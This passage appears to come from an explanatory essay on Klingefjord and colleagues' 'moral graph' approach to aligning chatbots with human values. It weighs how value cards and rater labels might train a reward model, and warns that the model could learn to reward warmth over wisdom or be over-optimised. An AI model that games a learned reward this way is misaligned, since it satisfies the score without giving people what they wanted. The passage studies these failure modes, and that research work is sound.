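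The second method also assumes that a reply based on a wiser card is a better reply. A language model might write a clumsy reply from an excellent card and a thoughtful one from a mediocre card, and the labels would still favour the clumsy one. Or replies based on higher-ranking cards might only sound warmer, because the cards do. The reward model could then learn to reward warmth, which would make the chatbot warmer but not wiser.

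Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a moral graph will reduce over-optimisation, which is training that raises a score so far that it no longer reflects what people wanted. Each value applies only in certain contexts, so a chatbot is less likely to pursue one value everywhere. They concede that a chatbot could still take a value too far within a context. If raters misjudged one pair of cards, the damage should mostly stay in the contexts where those cards apply. Limiting values to contexts would help much less if raters tended to approve of any well-told story, since that error could affect every context.
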